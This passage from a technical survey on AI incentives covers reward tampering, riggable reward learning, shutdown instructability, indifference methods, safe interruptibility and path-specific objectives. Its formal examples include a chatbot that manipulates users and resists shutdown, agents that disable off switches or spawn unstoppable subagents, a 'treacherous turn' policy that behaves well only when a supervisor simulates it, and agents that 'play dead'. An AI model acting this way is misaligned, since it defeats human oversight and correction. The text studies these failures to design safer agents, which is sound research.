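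The reward then also depends on the agent's predictive model. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the state is 1 rather than 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the second model replaced the first, an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its model. An agent that ignores them has no instrumental goal to influence its model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

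Belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. If it doesn't, the agent can get unearned reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also reveal at some point whether the task is complete, because beliefs contain no information that the history lacks.

### Influenceable and riggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues address the same problem in a different formalism. They start from a *learning process* $\rho$, a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the complete history $h$ of an agent's actions and observations. The agent maximises whichever reward function it ends up with. They ask whether this process lets the agent discover a fact about its reward function or choose the function.

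A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment $\mu$, such that for every reward function $R$ and history $h$

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

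where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the interaction, the expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, since either parent says "banker" half the time. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by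 choosing which parent to ask.

Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the career. The child still asks her, for a total of $10 - 1 = 9$, because asking the father would lead to medicine and a total of 1. Yet asking the mother is worse under either reward function taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward in this way, with certainty and under every reward function the agent might learn.

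They also trained agents on a small grid with the parents on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, and a penalty of 0.1 per turn. The counterfactual agent takes the correct career to be the one the mother would have named. The standard agent's reward function gives each career equal weight until the agent asks a parent, and then depends on which parent it asked first.

| Situation | Standard agent's own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
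|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first situation, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking anyone, because an answer would remove its claim to half the banker's reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. The "true" rewards treat the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent defines its goal the same way, so some of that agent's advantage comes from the scoring. The standard agent's pointless question and its refusal to ask are still clear faults.

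The two formalisms overlap a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to the 2019 paper's incentive for feedback tampering, and direct learning and the counterfactual design are both uninfluenceable by their definition. Their framework has no counterpart to the ignoring agent, because its agents always maximise the reward function they finally learn. An ignoring agent can have a reward function that is easy to manipulate and still have no incentive to manipulate it. This matters because Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their remedy requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance, such as what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

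Even an unriggable process can allow manipulation. In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets 1 if its own side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

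One can describe the same situation in a way that involves no manipulation. Suppose the action turns the coin over, and the correct reward function depends on how the coin would have landed without the action. The probabilities and the agent's best strategy stay the same, but the reward function is now a fixed fact, and the agent merely arranges to play the side that it wants to lose. No experiment on the game could distinguish the two descriptions, because nobody can flip the same coin both with and without the action.

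### What counts as the reward function

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their own definition also depends on how the environment is described. Whether reward function tampering has occurred depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the implemented reward function and which ways of changing it one regards as intended. A standard MDP labels neither, so there is no way to say whether tampering has occurred in it.

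We can see why by combining the state and the reward parameters of the gridworld into one larger state, $X_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$, and defining $R'(X_t) = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The result is an ordinary MDP whose reward function $R'$ never changes. The standard agent, which sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything, solves this MDP. Someone who found its behaviour undesirable could only say that $R'$ was a bad choice of reward, which would make the behaviour gaming. The current-function remedy can't be stated without separating the parameters from the rest of the state again.

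The labels also distinguish tampering from correction. The agent's action influences the reward function in both cases, because the parameters change whether the agent steps on the user's tile or a parameter tile. The intended conditions record that the designer approves only of the change made through the user's tile.

Armstrong and colleagues face the same limit. Averaging the reward functions that a learning process might select, weighted by their probabilities given the history, produces a single ordinary reward function over histories. They point out that one cannot tell from this function whether the process was riggable. They therefore judge the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour, so somebody must first specify that process.

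The designer of the recommender from the opening section has to decide where to draw this line. If she treats the user's mood as part of the world, agitating people is an ordinary way to earn clicks, and the system shows the heated post. If she treats it as part of the process that computes the reward, agitating people is tampering. The system could instead score posts by the user's current mood. For a settled user, it would then show the calm post, which that user clicks with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the heated post.

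## Following instructions and accepting shutdown

In the gridworld, a correction helped only if the agent met the user and then acted on the new parameters. Telling a system to stop is a more direct way to correct it. An optimal agent follows that instruction as long as the instruction gives it information it needs, but may ignore it once the agent has another source of that information.

### When an instruction is worth following

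Suppose an agent has a plan that is harmful with probability 0.3. Proceeding has utility 1 if the plan is safe and −2 if it is harmful, and stopping has utility 0. Before the agent decides, a human examines the plan and says "stop" or "go". She gives the right instruction 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the plan is harmful. In the diagram, an arrow runs from harm to the instruction, an information link runs from the instruction to the decision, and arrows run from both harm and the decision to the utility.

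Without the instruction, the agent does best by proceeding, which earns $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.1$ on average. An agent that obeys goes ahead with 90 per cent of the safe plans and 10 per cent of the harmful ones, so it earns

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.57.$$

Always stopping earns 0 and doing the opposite of the instruction earns −0.47, so obeying is the only optimal policy. Because changing the instruction changes what this policy does, the instruction has a response incentive.

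The response incentive disappears if the agent can observe directly whether the plan is harmful. Harm and the decision together d-separate the instruction from the utility, so the instruction is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction removes its link to the decision. The optimal agent goes ahead with every safe plan and gets an expected utility of 0.7. In 7 per cent of cases, the human tells it to stop a safe plan and it carries on.

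Nobody is worse off in that example, because the agent does know better. Real agents are more likely to have an imperfect source of information. Suppose the agent has a harm detector that is right with probability $q$ and whose errors are independent of the human's. Once $q$ exceeds about 0.885, the agent does better to proceed when the human says "stop" but the detector indicates a safe plan. Above about 0.913, it also does better to stop when the human says "go" but the detector indicates harm, so it follows the detector alone. An agent that wrongly believes its detector is 95 per cent accurate will also follow the detector alone. If the true accuracy is 60 per cent, it earns 0.18, when it could have earned 0.57 by obeying the human.

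The best-known model of this kind is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In it, an AI that serves a rational and fully informed human never has an incentive to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human observes everything and finds that differences in information affect shutdown incentives in unexpected ways. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), one of these results shows that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

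*The Veto Variable* (2026) says this kind of deference requires an agent to have calibrated uncertainty about its objective and to treat the human's interventions as reasonably rational evidence about that objective. The paper also cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that, when the human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her inferred preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders. In the example, the loss from obedience is the difference between 0.7 and 0.57.

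A response incentive also does not guarantee obedience. If the human in the example gave the right instruction only 10 per cent of the time, the optimal agent would do the opposite of whatever she said and again earn 0.57. The diagram and the response incentive would be the same. Everitt and colleagues remark that an incentive to respond to a shutdown button may be desirable, so that the system shuts down when asked. But an agent could also respond to the button by speeding up.

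### The shutdown problem

The agent in the example cannot affect what the human says. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a worst case in which an AI system has an incentive to ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions to keep pursuing a misspecified goal. A model of manipulation needs a decision before the instruction as well as one after it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a *shutdown problem* as a SCIM in which one agent makes two decisions and which contains the path

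$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U,$$

where each step may run through other variables. $D_1$ is what the agent does before the human's request $H$, and $D_2$ is what it does afterwards. $H = 0$ is a request to shut down, $S = 0$ means that the system has shut down, and $U$ is the human's utility. The agent may be maximising something else. A longer interaction can be treated as a series of such problems, with $D_2$ as the current decision and $D_1$ as all the earlier ones.

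The decision $D_2$ and the shutdown event $S$ are separate variables because an agent that decides to shut down may be unable to. For example, it may have used $D_1$ to create other agents that keep running without it, and $S = 0$ requires those to shut down too. Separate variables also allow for a human who forces a shutdown, in which case $H$ determines $S$ whatever the agent decides.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user's hidden values $L$ are equally likely to be 1 (the conversation is good for the user) or 0 (it is bad). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user ($M = 1$) or not ($M = 0$). The user's request $H$ equals $L$ unless the chatbot manipulates the user, which reverses the request. The chatbot then decides whether to shut down, perhaps by opening a new chat window when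 the user has asked it to stop. The user's utility is 1 if a good conversation continues, −1 if a bad one continues, and 0 after shutdown.

| Manipulates the user | Response to the request | If the conversation is bad | If the conversation is good | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Obeys | Stops | Continues | 1/2 |
| No | Does the opposite | Continues | Stops | −1/2 |
| Yes | Obeys | Continues | Stops | −1/2 |
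| Yes | Does the opposite | Stops | Continues | 1/2 |

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the utility of a neutral outcome. This is a low standard. A chatbot that never stops, as its training objective favours, meets it with an expected utility of exactly 0, even though half its users would be better off without it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

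The informal goal behind this work is *corrigibility*. Nate Soares and colleagues used the term in 2015 for agents that tolerate or assist correction, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to shut them down. Carey and Everitt's version of it for the shutdown problem is *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions.

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the request is to shut down, $P_\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$.
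- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever her information $\mathbf{pa}^H$ implies that shutdown would be better than letting the agent proceed, so
$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] > 0 \implies H = 0.$$
- *Caution*: shutting down does no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Obedience uses an intervention, so it covers requests that the human would never make. A weaker form, obedience *on distribution*, covers only requests that occur with positive probability. Vigilance is a condition on the human, but the agent has to ensure it, for instance by not deceiving her. A human who requests shutdown more often than necessary can still be vigilant. Caution is needed because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a hospital's system had quietly taken over every ventilator, a vigilant human would have no reason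 to shut it down.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is beneficial. To prove this, take each state of information that the human can be in. If shutdown would be better, vigilance means that she requests it and obedience means that it happens, so her expected utility equals what shutdown gives. If shutdown would not be better, her expected utility is at least what shutdown gives, by the definition of "better". Averaging over all states of information yields

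$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{\mathbf{pa}^H} P_\pi(\mathbf{pa}^H)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] \;\geq\; \sum_{\mathbf{pa}^H} P_\pi(\mathbf{pa}^H)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

where the last step is caution. The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises anything, which makes it unlike most results about incentives.

Vigilance depends on what the human knows, as the stop-or-go example shows. Suppose her inspection of the plan is 90 per cent accurate and she gives the instruction it indicates. She is vigilant because she lets a plan through only when her information favours it. Suppose instead that she always sees whether a plan is harmful but gives the wrong instruction one time in ten. She is not vigilant, because she sometimes lets through a plan she knows to be harmful. An obedient agent earns 0.57 in both cases, but its policy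 is shutdown instructable only in the first.

Most of Soares and colleagues' criteria carry over. Obedience requires the agent to assist with shutdown, keep the route from the request to the shutdown event working, and make sure any agents it has created stop as well. The ban on manipulation carries over only in part. The agent cannot use threats or deception to escape a shutdown that the human needs, but Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate the human into being vigilant, provided other good effects outweigh the harm.

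Opinions differ on whether an agent may try to cause its own shutdown. In Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent must not try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent might rightly encourage people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

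Carey and Everitt's definition also concerns behaviour, whereas corrigibility is partly about what an agent attempts. They count this as an advantage because behaviour can be tested without access to the agent's internals. But the definition applies to an agent and a particular human together, so a test with attentive engineers is weak evidence about the same system with a tired operator.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, as illustrated by the chatbot that never stops. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that net human benefit and corrigibility are logically independent in general. An agent can remain responsive to human control and still produce bad outcomes, for example when the people controlling it choose badly.

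### Stopping without being told

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. An alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it is certain to shut down whenever shutdown would be better given the human's information. A shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial, and the proof is the same except that it omits the steps about requests and obedience. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned.

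The reverse does not hold, as the last row of the chatbot table shows. A chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask stops exactly when the conversation is bad for them. It is shutdown aligned, and its users do as well as they would with an honest and obedient chatbot. It fails only the obedience condition. Even the vigilance condition holds, because it takes account of what the agent will actually do, and no user lets a harmful conversation continue.

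A shutdown aligned agent sometimes has to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is at least weakly shutdown instructable, meaning obedient on distribution, if it doesn't shut down indiscriminately, its decision determines whether shutdown occurs, it is cautious, and it remains uncertain about the human's values. Roughly, the uncertainty condition requires that if the human ever requests shutdown or isn't vigilant, the agent's observations always leave some chance that shutdown is better. The manipulative chatbot violates this condition because it knows that it has reversed the request, so when a user says "stop", it is certain that the user would benefit from continuing.

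One can object to the manipulative chatbot even though it does not harm its users, because they have no control over it. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a test for control called *non-obstruction*. The test considers changes in what the human wants and the resulting changes in what she asks for. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to these changes if it still does at least as well as shutdown after each of them.

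Suppose the chatbot's users come to care only about being obeyed, with a utility of 1 if the chatbot does what they ask and −1 if it does not. The manipulative chatbot disobeys every request, so the expected utility is −1. Always shutting down would give 0, because half the users asked for shutdown. The manipulative chatbot is therefore obstructive. The honest and obedient chatbot gives an expected utility of 1.

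Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. For the forward direction, they show that the policy stays obedient when the human's wishes or habits change, because such a change does not affect what the agent does when an intervention sets the request to "shut down". For the converse, if the agent would disobey in even one situation, they construct a human who makes a request in that situation and suffers an enormous loss when the agent ignores it.

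This explains why the definition requires certainty and covers requests that never occur in practice. It is also a reason to prefer instructability to alignment, since a shutdown-aligned agent serves the human well only as long as its beliefs about her are correct. The theorem does not require caution, so a non-obstructive agent could still make itself indispensable.

### Indifference methods and learning what the human wants

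Several earlier proposals try to produce agents that accept shutdown by changing their objective. An agent that maximises long-term reward usually loses reward if it shuts down, so it has a reason to prevent the request. *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for the loss. The agent has a task reward $R^N$ and a shutdown reward $R^S$ that favours shutting down. If the request arrives, it receives $R^S$ plus a compensation of

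$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0],$$

so it expects the same total whether or not the human asks it to stop. At its first decision, it maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$, as if no shutdown request could come. At its second, it shuts down if asked, because the compensation is already fixed and only $R^S$ is left to gain.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, replaces the conditional expectations with interventions. The agent chooses its whole policy to maximise

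$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H = 0)].$$

It prepares for both instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it receives. This is a kind of path-specific objective, the subject of the next section.

The two methods differ when the agent can disable its own shutdown in advance. Suppose it can earn 10 by delegating its task to a subagent that nobody can stop, or 9 by doing the task itself. A utility indifferent agent plans as if no request will come, so it delegates. A causally indifferent agent with a penalty of $k$ for failing to shut down values delegating at $10 - k$ and doing the task itself at 9, so it does the task itself if $k$ is above 1.

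Carey and Everitt say that both methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the request. For causal indifference, this follows from the formula. Utility indifference conditions on $H = 1$ instead of setting it, so the agent could still gain by influencing the request. Suppose a task pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent could arrange for people to shut it down exactly when the task was going to fail, $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$ would rise from 0.5 to 1. The same arrangement gains nothing under $do(H = 1)$, because the request no longer depends on the task's outcome.

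Both methods can still produce manipulation as a side effect. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, the human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and without manipulation she requests it exactly when she wants it. Manipulation sometimes prevents her from asking. Neither kind of agent gains anything from suppressing the request, but manipulation increases the task reward even with the request held fixed, so both manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. When she fails to ask for a shutdown that she needs, her utility is −4. Her average utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down.

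For this reason, the guarantees for indifference rest on the strong assumption that the agent's best policy happens to keep the human vigilant. Under that assumption, causal indifference gives a shutdown instructable policy if the policy is also cautious, an obedient policy exists, and the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. Utility indifference gives only the weak form of shutdown instructability and requires more assumptions. The human must have some chance of giving each instruction under every policy, every policy must be cautious, and the agent must still be able to obey no matter what it did at its first decision.

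Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the direct learning designs from the previous section, makes the human's utility the agent's objective. The agent has no reason to act against what it believes she wants, but it does not need to obey her either. In the chatbot example, honesty with obedience and manipulation with disobedience both give the human a utility of 1/2, so the agent is indifferent between them, and any slight advantage to manipulation would lead the agent to choose it.

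A second counterexample by Carey and Everitt has such an advantage. The human wants one of three options, numbered 0 to 2, and the agent can manipulate her before she reports which. In one model of her, manipulation moves the report up by one, with 2 becoming 0, and in another it moves the report down by one. An agent that is confident in either model manipulates her, reverses the shift it expects and chooses accordingly. This gives her slightly more than 2/3 if its model is right and −2/3 if the other model is right. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she says gives her 2/3 under both models.

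| Method | What the agent no longer gains from | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Preventing a request in order to keep its task reward | Manipulate the human for other reasons, or create subagents that cannot be stopped |
| Causal indifference | Influencing the request, or losing its ability to shut down | Manipulate the human for other reasons, or leave her uninformed |
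| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Acting against what it believes the human wants | Manipulate or disobey her when it is confident in its model of her |

### Making the three conditions into constraints

Since none of these methods reliably gives shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt propose to require it directly. Their algorithm maximises any reward $R$ over policies, subject to the constraints

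$$P_\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1, \qquad P_\pi(\text{human is vigilant}) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

If any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one. The result is immediate, because the constraints are the definition.

Vigilance and caution are *value-laden* because both definitions contain the human's true utility function, so checking the constraints requires knowing it. But a designer who knew it could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people from mistakes in the utility function they had specified. Carey and Everitt acknowledge these problems, and say that an algorithm that takes the true utility function as an input would not be a satisfactory solution.

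Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that need less knowledge of human values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, or an agent could learn to explain its plan's consequences. Interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal computations, might detect lying. To promote caution, an objective can penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. They expect some existing methods to fall short, since the theorem on non-obstruction requires vigilance with probability one. If a method ensures vigilance 99 per cent of the time, its safety depends on what happens in the other 1 per cent, which the definitions do not limit.

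The definition of obedience does not refer to human values, but the agent still needs a concept of shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents could be useless. Carey and Everitt think the system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruption

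In practice, an agent's response to shutdown depends on its learning algorithm as well as its objective. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in 2016 under the name *safe interruptibility*. They considered agents whose policy a supervisor sometimes replaces with another, and asked which algorithms learn as if these interruptions had not happened.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises this setting with the *modified-action Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ actually occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary process, this is the probability that the policy assigns to $a$, but here it can also represent the effect of a supervisor who blocks an action, a damaged motor or an inspector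 who reads the policy before allowing it to run.

An agent might resist such modifications in two ways. It might steer towards states where the modifications restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an *adversarial state incentive*. Or it might choose a policy that does not trigger the modifications, such as one that looks harmless to an inspector, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

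Neither can arise unless the policy depends on $P_A$, so the question is whether the quantity that an algorithm optimises gives it a reason to respond to $P_A$. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its estimates settle where

$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right],$$

with $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. The maximum ranges over the actions that the agent could choose next, whether or not a supervisor would let them happen, so $P_A$ does not appear. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal without any modifications, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks some action would prevent that.

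Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action. It has two versions when actions can be modified. *Virtual* Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy and ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. *Empirical* Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs, so it accounts for future modifications but not the current one. This gives it an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, can have both incentives.

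Earlier researchers observed that Sarsa adapts to modifications and Q-learning does not. They thought the cause was the difference between *on-policy* algorithms, which evaluate the policy they are following, and *off-policy* algorithms, which need not. This explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets its choice 90 per cent of the time. In simulation, it receives a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it receives 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Each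 algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

They also used two grid environments from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky on the route gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. The average rewards below are for the simulation task and follow from its rules.

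| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

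Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. An agent that did the task in reality without exploiting the flaw would average only 1.8. Langlois and Everitt describe the winning policy as a kind of "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because these agents let the supervisor see that the reward is flawed.

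Ignoring modifications has a drawback, as the whisky example shows. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what the algorithm treats as a modification. If Q-learning records the move the agent intended rather than the one that occurred, it treats the effects of drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The same kind of labelling separated reward tampering from ordinary reward seeking. The method requires the modification to depend only on the policy's choice in the current state, so it couldn't be used for a supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

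An ignoring agent in the previous section's gridworld had a similar blind spot by design, since it planned as if its current reward function would always apply. Here the blind spot comes from the algorithm's learning rule and needs no special objective. But the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which large systems cannot do. Langlois and Everitt also ran REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward, in an environment that tends to do the opposite of what the policy prefers. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left an explanation to future work. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, the family REINFORCE belongs to, so these results do not predict how such models will respond to interruption. A later section describes tests of their responses.

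A policy that accepts shutdown during testing may not do so elsewhere. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) represent shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave, and ask whether agents still reach those states when the environment changes slightly. This standard is weaker than shutdown instructability because it lets an agent resist for a while or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually stops.

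One of Gunter and colleagues' results concerns near-optimal policies. Suppose that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum then does so in fewer than $N + 1$ steps on average, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. By their measure of similarity, adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

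## Leaving a causal path out of the objective

Causal indifference changes an agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing a shutdown request. A designer can do the same for any variable. An instrumental control incentive arises from causal paths that run from the decision through the variable to the utility, so the designer can compute the objective as though the decision had no effect along those paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this into a general method. A *path-specific objective* counts the decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores its effects along others.

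The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate* variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One example is a user's political beliefs, which a designer may have no defensible way to rank. Another is the price of an asset that a trading system may not lawfully manipulate. The program that computes the reward is also delicate, because an agent that alters it can remove any penalty for doing so.

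An agent with such an objective may still change the delicate variable as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it seldom does harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

### The objective and its default

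Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar d$ a *default* decision that the designer chooses. The agent scores each possible decision $d$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{d,\,Z_{\bar d}}\,],$$

the expected utility if it decided $d$ but $Z$ took the value that it would have had under $\bar d$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a similar nested counterfactual, but there the decision stays fixed and $Z$ changes. Subtracting the expected utility of the default gives what Pearl in 2001 called a *path-specific effect*. That utility is the same for every $d$, so subtracting it does not affect which decision is best.

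In a task with several steps, actions can also reach the delicate variables indirectly, through the rest of the state, so the designer has to cut the arrows into the delicate variables from both the actions and the rest of the state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables. They assume later actions follow a fixed policy, which leaves a single decision, and then apply the path test. With those arrows cut, no directed path leads from the action to a delicate variable.

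In the recommender from the opening section, the user's state is the delicate variable. If the default is the calm post, the objective scores both posts as if the user's state were "settled". The calm post scores 0.5 and the heated one 0.4, so the system shows the calm post. The system's actual click rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

The result depends on the default.

| Default policy | User's state in the objective | Calm post scores | Heated post scores | Optimal post |
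|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calm | Settled | 0.5 | 0.4 | Calm |
| Either post with equal probability | Settled or agitated, equally likely | 0.55 | 0.65 | Heated |
| Always heated | Agitated | 0.6 | 0.9 | Heated |

With these numbers, the system shows the calm post only if the default policy would show the heated one less than a quarter of the time. Even a seemingly neutral default, such as picking posts at random, leaves the system's behaviour unchanged here.

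Farquhar and colleagues recommend setting the default by simulating what would happen to the delicate variable under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who cannot do this can use a rule for how the variable usually develops, or hold the variable at its present value. In each case, the default must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Several designs from earlier sections fit this pattern. For example, optimising the current reward function holds that function at its present value, and the counterfactual reward function takes its value from a safe policy.

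An example in the paper shows how the agent treats changes it did not seek. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the objective treats the person's position as fixed at its present value, pushing appears to gain nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, although the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

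### Harm without an incentive

Suppose settled users click on heated posts with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. With the user held at "settled", the heated post now scores 0.55 against 0.5 for the calm one, so the system shows the heated post. The real user becomes agitated and clicks with probability 0.9. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's state, but it still shows the heated post and agitates the user, exactly as the original click-maximising system did.

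In this version, the user's state is not stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger for a user whose current views make radicalising content the most interesting content. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. A single counterexample can disprove stability, but they say that nobody knows how to prove it.

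A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the ordinary click objective whenever a user becomes agitated. Any penalty above 0.4 would make the calm post optimal with either set of numbers. But to set the penalty, the designer must judge how bad agitation is, which the path-specific method was meant to make unnecessary.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulation by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics the system shows them. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours recommenders that make their users more predictable. The path-specific versions computed the score used to rank recommenders with user preferences held at a default.

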